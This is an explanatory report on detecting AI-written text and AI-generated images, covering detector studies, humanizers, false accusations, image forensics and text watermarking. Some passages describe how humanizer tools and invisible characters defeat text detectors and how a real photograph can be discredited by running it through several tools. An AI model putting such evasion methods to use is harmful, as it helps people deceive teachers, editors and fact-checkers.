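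Garland says these inputs are only illustrations, and recent tests suggest that the overlap is far smaller in published writing. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues described earlier, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written English documents and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. With a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be up to about 0.03%. With these figures, Garland's formula gives at most about one human document in 3,000 within 0.05 of AI output. The figures also imply a TV of about 0.97 or more for those collections. The theory alone therefore doesn't show that detection is unreliable, at least for text pasted straight from a chatbot.

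A narrow assignment could bring human and AI writing closer together. Garland expects more overlap when every student must summarise the same article in 500 words than when they write about their own experience. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *TSM-Bench*, where six models did jobs that Wikipedia editors give them, such as summarising an article or making a biased sentence neutral, in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Detectors did worse on these texts than on articles written from only a title. Accuracy fell by up to 10% for detectors trained on the task, up to 20% for ready-made ones and up to 32% for methods that need no training. The six models date from around 2024, and the 12 detectors didn't include Pangram or GPTZero.

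### A test on 642 abstracts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about academic accusations. The team collected 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They used Gemini 3 Flash to make three new versions of each by refining the abstract alone, refining it with the full article for context, and writing a new abstract from the article. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored every text, and the team counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. They then ran all the texts through a humanizer, Undetectable AI, and scored them again.

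| Share of abstracts flagged | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone, 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Refined from the abstract alone, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written from the article, 2013–2015 | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Written from the article, 2023–2025 | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions after the humanizer, 2013–2015 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
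| All three AI versions after the humanizer, 2023–2025 | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The first row is evidence in the detectors' favour, since neither wrongly flagged any of the older abstracts as AI-generated. But with a sample of 306 texts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The flags on recent originals aren't necessarily mistakes. Nobody knows which of those authors used AI, so Karr and colleagues report a flag rate and not a false positive rate. It varied widely by field:

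| Recent originals flagged | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Either political scientists and theologians use AI more, or the detectors mistake their ordinary prose for AI. Karr and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because texts with more long words and more words from a standard academic list tended to score higher. But they calculated those correlations on originals and AI rewrites together, so the pattern may only show that AI uses more of these words. The detectors also flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, and they should have flagged some if ordinary theological prose were enough to trigger them. Greater use of AI therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

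The refined abstracts matter most to the critics' case. A researcher who writes her own abstract and has a chatbot improve it may be following her university's rules, yet Pangram would probably flag the abstract. Someone who has a chatbot write the entire abstract and then runs it through a humanizer would almost certainly pass. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is more likely to be punished than deliberate evasion.

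Karr and colleagues supply most of the qualifications this conclusion needs. Their prompt asked Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. That goes well beyond correcting grammar, and a university might well forbid it. Because a model had rewritten these abstracts, a detector that flags them has correctly found AI wording, and whether the flag is a mistake depends on the rules. For the same reason, they warn against treating the flags on refined abstracts and the misses on humanized ones as two error rates from a single test, since a refined abstract counts as human work in the first and as AI work in the second. They also studied published abstracts instead of student essays.

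Reducing each score to a yes or no discards the grades of assistance that both companies now offer. But moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 hardly changed the results, and at least a quarter of the refined older abstracts got Pangram's maximum score, so they scored no lower than a text that Gemini had written from scratch would have.

### Detectors and rules that don't match

Another type of detector, based on how predictable the text is, gives nearly the opposite result on edited text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 human texts and had four small open models either write a new text or rewrite the human one. They set each detector to flag 1% of the human originals. Binoculars caught 93.5% of the new texts but only 15.1% of the rewritten human ones, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% and 30.8%. When a model rewrote its own text, both detectors still caught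 about 80%.

A student who has a chatbot polish her essay could easily pass Binoculars and fail Pangram. Binoculars would be wrong if her school forbids all AI wording, and Pangram would be wrong if the school allows polishing. An institution that buys a detector is in effect choosing which rule to enforce, often without realising it.

Dycke and colleagues tested this problem with AITDNA, the collection of logged texts described earlier. Because they knew how each text was written, they could score the same detectors under different definitions of "AI-generated". When the definition covered any document in which a model had written at least half the words, Pangram scored an F1 of 0.93 and GPTZero 0.91. Another definition followed a rule that a university might adopt, which allows writers to use AI only to polish their language. Both detectors' F1 fell to about 0.25 when they had to find the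 sentences that broke this rule. Pangram flagged 60% of the sentences that complied with it, and GPTZero flagged 54%.

The team had a model decide which requests counted as polishing, and its decisions agreed well with those of two human annotators. The second task is unfair to the detectors in one sense, because no detector sees the writer's request. The two best products were good at what they were designed to do. But many universities have a rule of the second kind, and a high score on the first task can't show that a student broke it.

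Even under the first definition, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of documents and GPTZero 11.5%. These rates don't apply to people who write without AI, because the "human" documents could be almost half AI-written and the team counted a verdict of "mixed" as a flag. Six of the eight open detectors did no better than a program that flags every document.

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, attribute much of the disagreement among researchers to such differences in definition. Most papers define AI-generated text so broadly that it includes translation and paraphrase, then test detectors on the output of simple requests. Geng and Poibeau conclude that people can use a detector's result as a reference but shouldn't treat it as decisive.

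### Conflicting results on humanizers

The near-total failure on humanized text in the Karr study seems to contradict the Chicago test by Jabarian and Imas, in which Pangram missed at most 5% of humanized passages, but the two tests had little in common. Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT on everyday writing in 2025. Karr and colleagues used Undetectable AI on academic abstracts in 2026, and tested a later version of Pangram on text from a newer model.

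A third set of results suggests that the choice of humanizer matters a great deal and that a humanizer's effect doesn't last. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports figures from a public leaderboard that tests 11 commercial humanizers against seven commercial detectors. In October 2026, the detectors gave StealthGPT's output an average probability of 0.60 of being human, compared with 0.13 for Undetectable AI's. Undetectable AI, which defeated both detectors in the Karr study, usually failed here, while StealthGPT, which barely affected Pangram in the Chicago study, often succeeded against this wider group.

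Companies that make detectors and humanizers keep updating their products, so any result, including Pangram's own figure for humanized text, may be out of date within months. A teacher who gets a "human" result can't tell whether her detector has caught up with the latest humanizers, and neither can a student who pays for a humanizer.

Some systems that detect humanized text also flag much human writing as AI. Karr and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Nano, a small general chatbot, on the abstracts. It still flagged most of the humanized ones, but also 46.7% of the human originals from 2013 to 2015. Wang and colleagues tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of possible answers, on 92 passages from US government agencies. It distinguished the human originals from humanized versions with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.654 for Binoculars. But with a cut-off of 0.5, Jev labelled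 24% of the human originals as AI.

### What humanizers do to facts

Humanizers can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues wrote a program to check whether numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting. Of the 33 AI-written texts on the October leaderboard, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts. In September, with different source texts, the range was 19% to 50%.

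The tools altered quoted phrases most, and none kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word. Only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The others, such as sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, can be reworded without making anything false. The tools altered at least one number or name in 11% to 58% of the texts, and 10 of the 11 tools did so in at least 20%.

The sample is small, and only AI systems checked the program's accuracy. The second system agreed with 26 of the 31 changes the program flagged. An open model did much better on the government passages, keeping at least 97% of numbers and names, but it reworded 67% to 78% of the quoted phrases, most of which were statements by real people. Tools that were better at fooling detectors seemed to preserve somewhat fewer details, but the relationship was too uncertain to rely on.

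An editor can reject an article solely because a quotation doesn't match what the speaker said, without determining who wrote the article. The writer can answer the charge by producing a recording.

### When human text changes too

Researchers usually test a detector's robustness by altering AI text and comparing it with untouched human text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) point out that human text also passes through grammar checkers, formatting tools and other software. They made the same changes to both kinds of text and tested nine open detectors, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents.

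The most extreme results came from invisible characters, which don't show on the page but change the text a detector processes. A simple detector based on average word probability had an AUROC of 0.752 on clean text. Its AUROC rose to 0.996 when only the AI texts contained the characters but fell to 0.576 when the human texts contained them too, because the detector was responding to the characters and not to who wrote the text. It flagged 98% of the altered human documents in one collection and all 1,440 in another, while Binoculars flagged 62% and 31%, respectively.

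Few honest writers will submit an essay full of invisible characters, so these figures far overstate an ordinary student's risk. The problem is also easy to fix. When Shill and Nandi removed the characters before scoring, the simple detector's false positive rate fell from 98.5% back to 1%. But removing characters cannot undo changes to the words themselves. The detector RADAR flagged 37% of human documents that had been translated into another language and back.

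Short texts caused errors even when they were unaltered. At 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts. Fast-DetectGPT kept its false positive rate at 1%, but the share of AI texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%. The test didn't include commercial detectors, which may already clean their input, but it shows that a detector's advertised false positive rate may not hold for text that has been through other software.

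### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair dates from 2023. Schnell describes how Liang and colleagues ran 91 human-written essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven popular detectors. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

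The detectors wrongly classified the essays as AI-generated because the essays had low perplexity. People writing in a second language often rely on common words and familiar constructions, which makes their text more predictable.

Later results are mixed. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to postgraduate study. According to Schnell, the detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers. Their job was easier than a university's, because they handled a single standard task and were trained on essays of exactly that kind. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study by Li and Wan in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English. Garland cites a 2026 evaluation by Hadra and colleagues for institutions that teach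 English as a foreign language, which concluded that current tools shouldn't be used to decide authorship.

The 61.3% figure is too old to cite against a current commercial detector such as Pangram 4. However, a low average error rate does not guarantee a low rate for every group. A university can check by running its detector on essays that its own students wrote under supervision and comparing the false positive rates for native and non-native speakers.

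A detector with no bias against non-native students' unaided writing could still burden them more than other students. They have more reason to use AI for translation or polishing, and the Karr study found that detectors often flag polished text. Karr and colleagues didn't test non-native writers separately, so the size of this effect is unknown. Where the rules allow such help, a student could be penalised for using it even though the detector worked as designed.

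### Accused writers

Some of the earliest accusations didn't involve a proper detector. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a 2023 news report about a professor who froze his students' grades after ChatGPT labeled their papers AI-written. Another 2023 report they cite describes a Washington Post journalist who tried Turnitin's new detector and found that it flagged an innocent student.

The problem has since spread from classrooms to publishing. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports for the American broadcaster NPR on writers who say that editors' detectors falsely accused them. The writers don't know what triggered the result, and some fear losing their reputation or a job before they can respond. Their accounts show how hard it is for an innocent writer to clear her name with only the finished text, but not how often detectors are wrong,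 since a guilty writer would also deny using AI.

Goedecke knows students who record their keystrokes or photograph their drafts in case they are accused of using AI, and others who change how they write to sound less like it. He also found that some free detectors exist mainly to sell humanizers, which gives their owners a reason to produce false alarms. One, JustDone, rated a post he had written himself as 90% AI and offered to fix it for $40 a month. A student who was frightened into accepting such an offer would end up with an AI-written essay in place of her own.

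Schnell suggests that a teacher who doubts that a student wrote an essay should question him about it. She can ask why he chose an example, where a claim came from, or whether the argument would hold under a new assumption, and base each question on his last answer. This gives her evidence that no detector can find in the essay, but it mainly tests whether he understands the work. A student who used a chatbot might do well if he studied its answer, and one who wrote every word might struggle because he is nervous or not fluent in spoken English.

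## Why detectors and people miss AI-generated images

The best text detectors now catch nearly all text pasted straight from a chatbot and rarely flag human writing. Image detectors have not matched that record. Many do well on their developers' test images but miss most of the AI images people share online.

### What image detectors look for

Many image detectors measure how a picture's pixels relate to one another, whatever the picture shows. One cue comes from upsampling. Generators often work on a small version of a picture and then enlarge it. To double the width and height, the software has to produce four pixels for every one it had, and it calculates them from the same few values. Neighbouring pixels therefore end up related in ways that differ from a camera's. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, bring this out by shrinking an image to half its size, enlarging it again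 and subtracting the result from the original:

residual = x − Up(Down(x))

where x is the image. What remains is the fine detail that enlarging can't restore, and its pattern can differ between photographs and AI images. The cue weakens when a new generator enlarges its pictures differently. It also weakens when a phone or website resizes the image, because resizing recalculates the pixels.

Cameras also leave a faint grain, and generators leave a different one, so some detectors filter out the visible scene and examine the noise. Others use a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones for a clear sky to very fine ones for hair. They check whether each band of waves is as strong as it would be in a photograph. JPEG compression and blurring both remove much of the finest detail. Ding and colleagues built a detector that combines pixel and frequency evidence.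 Its accuracy fell from about 88% to 60% when they blurred the images slightly, and to little better than guessing when they doubled the blur.

Another approach uses a large vision model, which has learned from a huge collection of images to turn any picture into a list of numbers. Developers train a small classifier to separate real from AI pictures using those numbers. This tends to work better across generators, but further training of the vision model can undo the benefit. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) trained extra layers of one vision model on a single collection of fakes. The model's AUROC rose from 0.994 to 0.999 on that collection but fell from 0.988 to 0.950 on five generators absent from the training data, because it had learned marks specific to the fakes it trained on.

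Reconstruction detectors measure how closely an image generator can reproduce a picture. The generator usually reproduces an AI image with fewer errors than a photograph, because the AI image contains only the sort of detail that such a model can make. But if the image came from a model very different from the detector's generator, the reproduction may have as many errors as a photograph's would. Compressing a photograph can also narrow the difference by removing detail that the generator would have got wrong.

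A screenshot can combine several of these problems, since it often resizes the picture and whoever posts it may compress it again. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector called B-Free caught 94% of the AI images in one standard collection, but only 48% in a collection built from pictures that people had sent through social platforms, captured from a screen or photographed again. The two collections contain different images, so this handling may not explain the whole drop.

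Even on clean files, detectors tend to learn the traces of the generators they trained on. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training images. Developers usually make them with fixed prompts and default settings, so those images cover only a small part of what a generator can produce. The team tuned a generator until it made realistic images that the detector wrongly passed, then retrained the detector on them, much as Pangram retrains its text classifier on its mistakes. Averaged over seven collections, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of real images passed) by 14.6% for one detector and 6.5% for another.

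### A test on 26 recent generators

Ding and colleagues published a collection of 253,200 images in November 2026. Half were made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-Image-2, Midjourney V7 and Nano Banana Pro, and the rest are real pictures of similar subjects. The team stripped the metadata and saved every file in the same format so that detectors couldn't use those differences to tell the two halves apart.

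They first ran 15 published detectors exactly as the developers had released them. Most were right about half the time, no better than guessing, mostly by labeling nearly everything as real. Three caught at most 0.2% of the AI images. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped them, because they hardly scored AI images higher than real ones. The most accurate detector, at 55.4%, caught a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged 22% of the real ones.

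The team then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection, or 12,660 images, and tested them on the rest. The score of one detector, AIDE, rose from 49.7% to 87.1%. The team's new detector, MAFDNet, scored highest at 88.5%. Some designs barely improved, but AIDE's rise suggests that it had failed mainly because its training examples were out of date.

MAFDNet's accuracy of 88.5% is too low for judging single pictures. It caught 87.3% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the real ones. If 100 of 1,000 pictures were AI-made, it would flag about 87 AI images and 93 real ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

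That figure also applies only to generators that MAFDNet had trained on, since the training and test images came from the same 26. On two collections that other teams had assembled, its accuracy was 69.8% and 68.3%, and in the second it flagged 47% of the real images as AI-generated. Unfamiliar generators can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because in the first collection it scored above its average, at 74.0% and 81.6%, on two generators absent from its training. It had probably also learned something about the collection it trained on, such as where the real pictures came from.

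A retrained detector can still do badly on images from other collections. As released, the detector LTD flagged only 4% of the AI images in the new collection, and 4% of the real ones. After retraining, it flagged 94% of the AI images in one of the outside collections, but also 90% of the real ones.

Every new generator reaches the public before detector companies can train on much of its output. A detector that is never updated will probably perform like the 15 released models once people switch to newer generators. Regular updates help, but the detector will still be least accurate just after a popular new generator comes out.

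*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey, supports this. It tested 23 released detector versions on 12 image collections, and the best averaged 75.0% accuracy. Average accuracy on images from Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7 was only 18% to 30%. Rankings changed so much between collections that a detector's high rank on one sometimes did not predict its rank on another. Several of the researchers work for ScamAI, which sells its own detector.

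### Fakes that people have shared

Most test collections take their images straight from generators or from accounts that openly post AI art. Yu and colleagues instead followed news events and online claims through regular automated searches of news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts. Human reviewers then checked each candidate and accepted it only if there was evidence about that particular image, such as its creator's admission, the original photograph or a watermark that fact-checkers had found. By October 2026 they had 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 real photographs of related subjects. The AI images include fabricated news scenes and some openly disclosed advertising.

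The team tested 24 systems: ten visual detectors of the kinds described above, six vision-language models trained to detect fakes, and eight general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

| System | AI images caught | Real photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Specialist vision-language models (average) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
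| General-purpose models (average) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (best overall) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

Even the best model missed 40% of the AI images. At least three-quarters of the 24 systems classified the same 222 AI images as real.

One visual detector, PE-518, averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight older collections, several of them gathered from social media, but only 60.6% on the circulating images. Its AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.566, so a different threshold would hardly have helped.

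The general-purpose models did better partly because they can use general knowledge about the world. Given an AI picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire, Kimi K3 flagged it because the sign had survived the fire. It also pointed to irregular letters and flames. GPT-5.6 accepted the same picture as real because the lighting and terrain looked right.

These models also use what surrounds a picture. For 126 of the AI images, the team compared the post as it appeared online with a crop of the picture alone. Cropping lowered the general-purpose models' catch rate by 12.8 percentage points on average. For the 12 posts where it removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and a caption describing the scene, the catch rate fell by 44.8 points. The visual detectors, which can't use captions, gained 5 points from cropping.

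World knowledge doesn't help much in judging whether a picture of somebody's broken phone is real. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as damaged goods, spoiled food and receipts, and had six generators make a counterpart to each. Four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, accepted every real photograph as genuine, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator to detect. The models Yu and colleagues tested are newer, so they might do better.

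The low false positive rates in the table may not hold for amateur photographs, because 565 of the 638 real pictures came from five news organisations' websites. The AI images had already circulated online, so some may also have been in the general-purpose models' training data.

### The parked vehicles

A small edit can do as much harm as an invented scene. In one case that Yu and colleagues collected, the Chinese outlet Dazhong News reported that someone had submitted an edited photograph as proof of clearing a fire hazard. The original shows two vehicles parked in front of a shop. In the edited version the vehicles are gone, and the rest of the scene looks much the same.

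The team gave both pictures to all 24 systems. To succeed, a system had to accept the original and flag the edit. None did.

The edited picture contains very little for a detector to find because nearly all of it shows a real street. Some detectors don't examine the whole picture. DRCT, for example, examines only the central 224 by 224 pixels, so it can miss an edit anywhere else. Others shrink the picture to a few hundred pixels a side, which can erase fine traces. A general-purpose model might have information that the Hollywood sign survived a fire, but it can't have any about what was parked outside one shop, and an empty space in front of a shop isn't suspicious.

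Newer editing tools make AI-altered images harder to detect. Giakoumoglou and colleagues explain that many of them redraw the entire picture to make a local change instead of pasting in a patch. This leaves no seam around the altered area for a forensic tool to find.

The failure on the parked vehicles was common. The collection has 20 such pairs of edit and original, and in 17 most systems accepted both pictures. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, getting eight pairs right, while PE-518 got none. B-Free gave the edit a higher score than the original in 13 pairs but classified both pictures correctly in only four, because its fixed threshold rarely fell between the two scores.

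An inspector who had both photographs would notice the missing vehicles at once. With only the edited one, she would learn more from visiting the shop than from running a detector. A visit would also keep her from being fooled by a genuine photograph that the owner took after moving the vehicles away for ten minutes.

### Better results from newer detectors

FOX, a detector developed by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, is good evidence that a detector can handle generators it hasn't trained on, though the AIGI-26 results might suggest otherwise. It uses DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without captions. The team gave DINOv3 only brief extra training and chose which version to keep by testing on images from an independent collection. Testing on familiar images would not have helped them choose, because nearly every version scored almost perfectly on those.

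FOX had an average AUROC of 0.974 across 14 generators absent from its training, compared with 0.937 for the next-best detector. Its lowest results were 0.900 on Adobe's Firefly and 0.907 on GPT-Image-2. It also held up better than its rivals on compressed, shrunken or blurred images, probably because DINOv3 was originally trained to treat rescaled and blurred versions of a picture as the same picture.

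This is progress, but a detector with a high AUROC on generator output may do worse on fakes in circulation. Yu and colleagues didn't test FOX, but they tested OmniAID, which also uses DINOv3. Its average AUROC was 0.968 on older collections, close to FOX's, but 0.721 on the circulating images, where its balanced accuracy was 62.5%.

FOX can also generate explanations of its verdicts. For a picture of a horse with a neon-blue tail, the explanation was that the colour didn't fit the scene and that the tail lacked the motion blur of the legs. Anyone can check such statements against the picture. But a separate language model writes the explanation after the detector reaches a verdict, and that model's instructions include the verdict. It would presumably give reasons for a wrong verdict too, so a fluent explanation shouldn't make anyone more confident in the result.

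### How well people do

Studies differ widely on how well people can tell AI-generated images from real ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people classified portraits as real or AI-generated and were right 54% of the time. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), more than 37,000 people correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real ones.

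The choice of images explains much of the difference. Pavão ran each prompt several times through Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic results. Kamali and colleagues also hand-picked their images, 450 from more than 3,000, but used older generators from 2024. Many of their pictures showed whole bodies or groups, which give a generator more chances to make a visible mistake. But subject matter can't account for much of the gap, because people still spotted 73% of the AI portraits in Kamali's set, so the newer generator probably mattered more.

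Kamali and colleagues also measured the effect of hand-picking images. They took 39 of their chosen images, ran the same prompts again at least 11 times each and kept every result. The chosen images were harder to spot than 84% of the 482 new ones. For one prompt, 37% of viewers recognised the chosen image as AI. Of 12 new images from that prompt, 42% of viewers recognised the most convincing, 59% a middling one and 83% the least convincing. A researcher using the same generator and prompt could therefore report that people are easily fooled or that they usually aren't, depending on which images were shown. Someone who sets out to deceive will also keep the best of many attempts, so results on hand-picked images are the better guide to deliberate fakes.

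Results differ widely even among portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that 1,664 people averaged 85.2% accuracy when judging whether portraits were real or made by ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. Two-thirds of the portraits were AI-generated, so anyone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%. That makes the 85.2% slightly less impressive, but people clearly found these portraits easier to judge than the ones from Midjourney v7. Accuracy fell with age, especially on phones, where it was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional year.

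Tan and colleagues did no hand-picking, and their 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time on average. They caught 93.0% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than guessing. Leaving out a generator or two would have changed the average considerably.

Looking for longer seems to help. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long each picture stayed on screen. People spotted 72% of AI images after one second and 82% after 20. Tan and colleagues found that slower answers were less accurate, but their participants set their own pace and probably spent longest on the hardest pictures. Someone scrolling through a feed sees each picture for closer to one second than 20.

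### Real photographs dismissed as fake

People also mistake real pictures for AI-generated ones. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic, including 51.3% of the real receipts. A customer with an honest claim could lose a refund this way.

Detection tools also mistake real images for AI-generated ones, at very different rates. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five tools on 15 authentic images of the US–Iran war from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). ScamAI flagged six as AI-generated, ZeroGPT flagged three, AI or Not flagged one, and Hive and Sightengine flagged none. With only 15 images, a tool that made no mistakes in the test could still wrongly flag up to about 18% of real images, but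 six errors out of 15 is clearly too many. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all cause false alarms, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these.

The team also made two edited versions of each image. For the light edit, they asked an AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unneeded parts of the background. For the heavy edit, they changed what the picture appeared to prove, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship. Sightengine flagged only 27% of the light edits but caught just five of the 15 heavy ones. AI or Not caught all 15 heavy edits but also flagged 87% of the light ones. A score for AI involvement doesn't measure what a reader wants to know, which is whether an edit changed the image's meaning. The tools also differ on how much editing counts, and at least one gave a different result from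 the others on 35 of the 45 images.

Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph could exploit these disagreements by running it through all five tools and posting only a result that labels it AI-generated. Between six and ten of the 15 authentic images were wrongly flagged by at least one tool.

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, it becomes easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers call this wider problem the liar's dividend. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who publicly and wrongly claimed that a real photograph of his opponent was AI-generated. Such claims don't require a detector, but a detector's score can make them look scientific.

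During the Iran war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café after false reports that a missile strike had killed or maimed him. Users on X shared a result from the detector Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and some called it proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues report that comparison with other footage of the same café confirmed the video was genuine. A filter or light edit seems to have blurred the background and triggered the result. Hive had made no mistakes on the 15 authentic images in a small test, but it still raised a false alarm on this video.

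A photograph can also deceive without any AI. Someone might post a real picture of a flood from ten years ago as if it showed this morning's. Yu and colleagues kept such cases out of their AI category, since nothing in the image itself is false. A detector that correctly labels the photo real could make the false claim more believable. To expose it, a reader has to find out when and where the picture was taken, by searching for earlier copies or checking any signed metadata still in the file.

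## Marking content when it is made

Detectors have to infer where a text or picture came from because nothing in an ordinary file records it. Supporters of marking want AI companies to have their models add a mark to everything they produce. A reader could then check for the mark instead of guessing from the style.

In 2022, while working at OpenAI, the University of Texas at Austin computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way to mark text as a model generates it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he observed that most misuses of a text model he could think of, from cheating on essays to mass-produced propaganda, depend on hiding the model's involvement. Making that involvement harder to hide would make all of these misuses harder.

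OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the record on request. Aaronson thought this might be necessary for serious crimes, but he saw two problems. Answering a search could reveal what other people had used the model for. And some text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, would match the record even though anyone could have written it.

### Choosing words with a key

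A language model uses a random number to choose among the likely next words (strictly, tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks). A watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows the digits could look through the moves afterwards and work out that they came from pi.

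Aaronson gave his exact rule in an interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. For each candidate word, a function takes the key, the candidate and the four words before it, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The numbers look random, but the same key and the same five words always give the same r. If the model has given the candidate a probability p, the software calculates

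r^(1/p)

and picks the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose a sentence about the weather could continue with "overcast", which has a probability of 0.75, or "grey", at 0.25. The function returns an r of 0.6 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". The results are 0.6^(1/0.75), or about 0.51, and 0.7^(1/0.25), or about 0.24, so "overcast" wins despite its lower r. "Grey" would have needed an r above 0.84 to win. Over many different sentences with these odds, "overcast" wins three-quarters of the time, as it would without the watermark.

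To check a text, someone with the key recalculates r for every word and adds up

score = Σ log(1/(1 − r))

She doesn't need the model or the prompt. The rule favours words with a high r, so marked text gets a higher total. A person writing without the key can't systematically favour those words.

Another kind of watermark splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists that change from word to word, and makes the green words slightly more likely. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, point out that this makes the model's writing worse because it changes the model's probabilities. Aaronson's scheme doesn't change these probabilities.

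### Twenty words and two hundred

The calculation is simplest when every choice is between two equally likely words. The rule then picks the word with the higher r. In unmarked text, each word adds an average of 1 to the score, with a variance of 1. In marked text, the average is 1.5, because r is always the larger of two random numbers.

*Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) states that the total score for unmarked text follows a gamma distribution. This distribution can be used to calculate how often a human text would score as high as the average marked text by chance.

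| Words | Average total, unmarked | Average total, marked | Gap in standard deviations | Unmarked texts that reach the marked average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 2.2 | about 1 in 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 3.5 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 200 | 200 | 300 | 7.1 | about 1 in 3 billion |

The gap grows in proportion to the number of words, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. At 200 words, a threshold of 250 would wrongly flag about one human text in 2,000 and miss about one marked text in 2,000. At 20 words, no threshold gives an acceptable result.

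Real text rarely offers a free choice at every word. Aaronson proved that the number of words needed grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/α)

where α is the chance of error that the checker will accept and δ is the average entropy per word. Entropy measures how open a choice is, and it is zero when only one word will do. Halving it quadruples the number of words needed. Demanding more confidence costs much less, since going from a 1% chance of error to 0.01% only doubles the length. The OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

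These calculations for unmarked text hold no matter who wrote it, which is a large advantage over the detectors described earlier. The r values don't depend on style, so a student writing in her second language is no more likely to score high than a novelist. Garland's problem of students who naturally write like a chatbot also goes away, because sounding like the model doesn't help anyone match its key. As Li and colleagues explain, a checker can therefore fix the false positive rate in advance without knowing the model's probabilities. She must avoid counting repeated phrases as new evidence, though.

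### Google's version

OpenAI never released Aaronson's watermark. Search Engine Journal reports that the company scrapped its plans after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text. A company that is the only one to watermark its text risks losing customers to competitors, especially customers who want to hide their use of AI.

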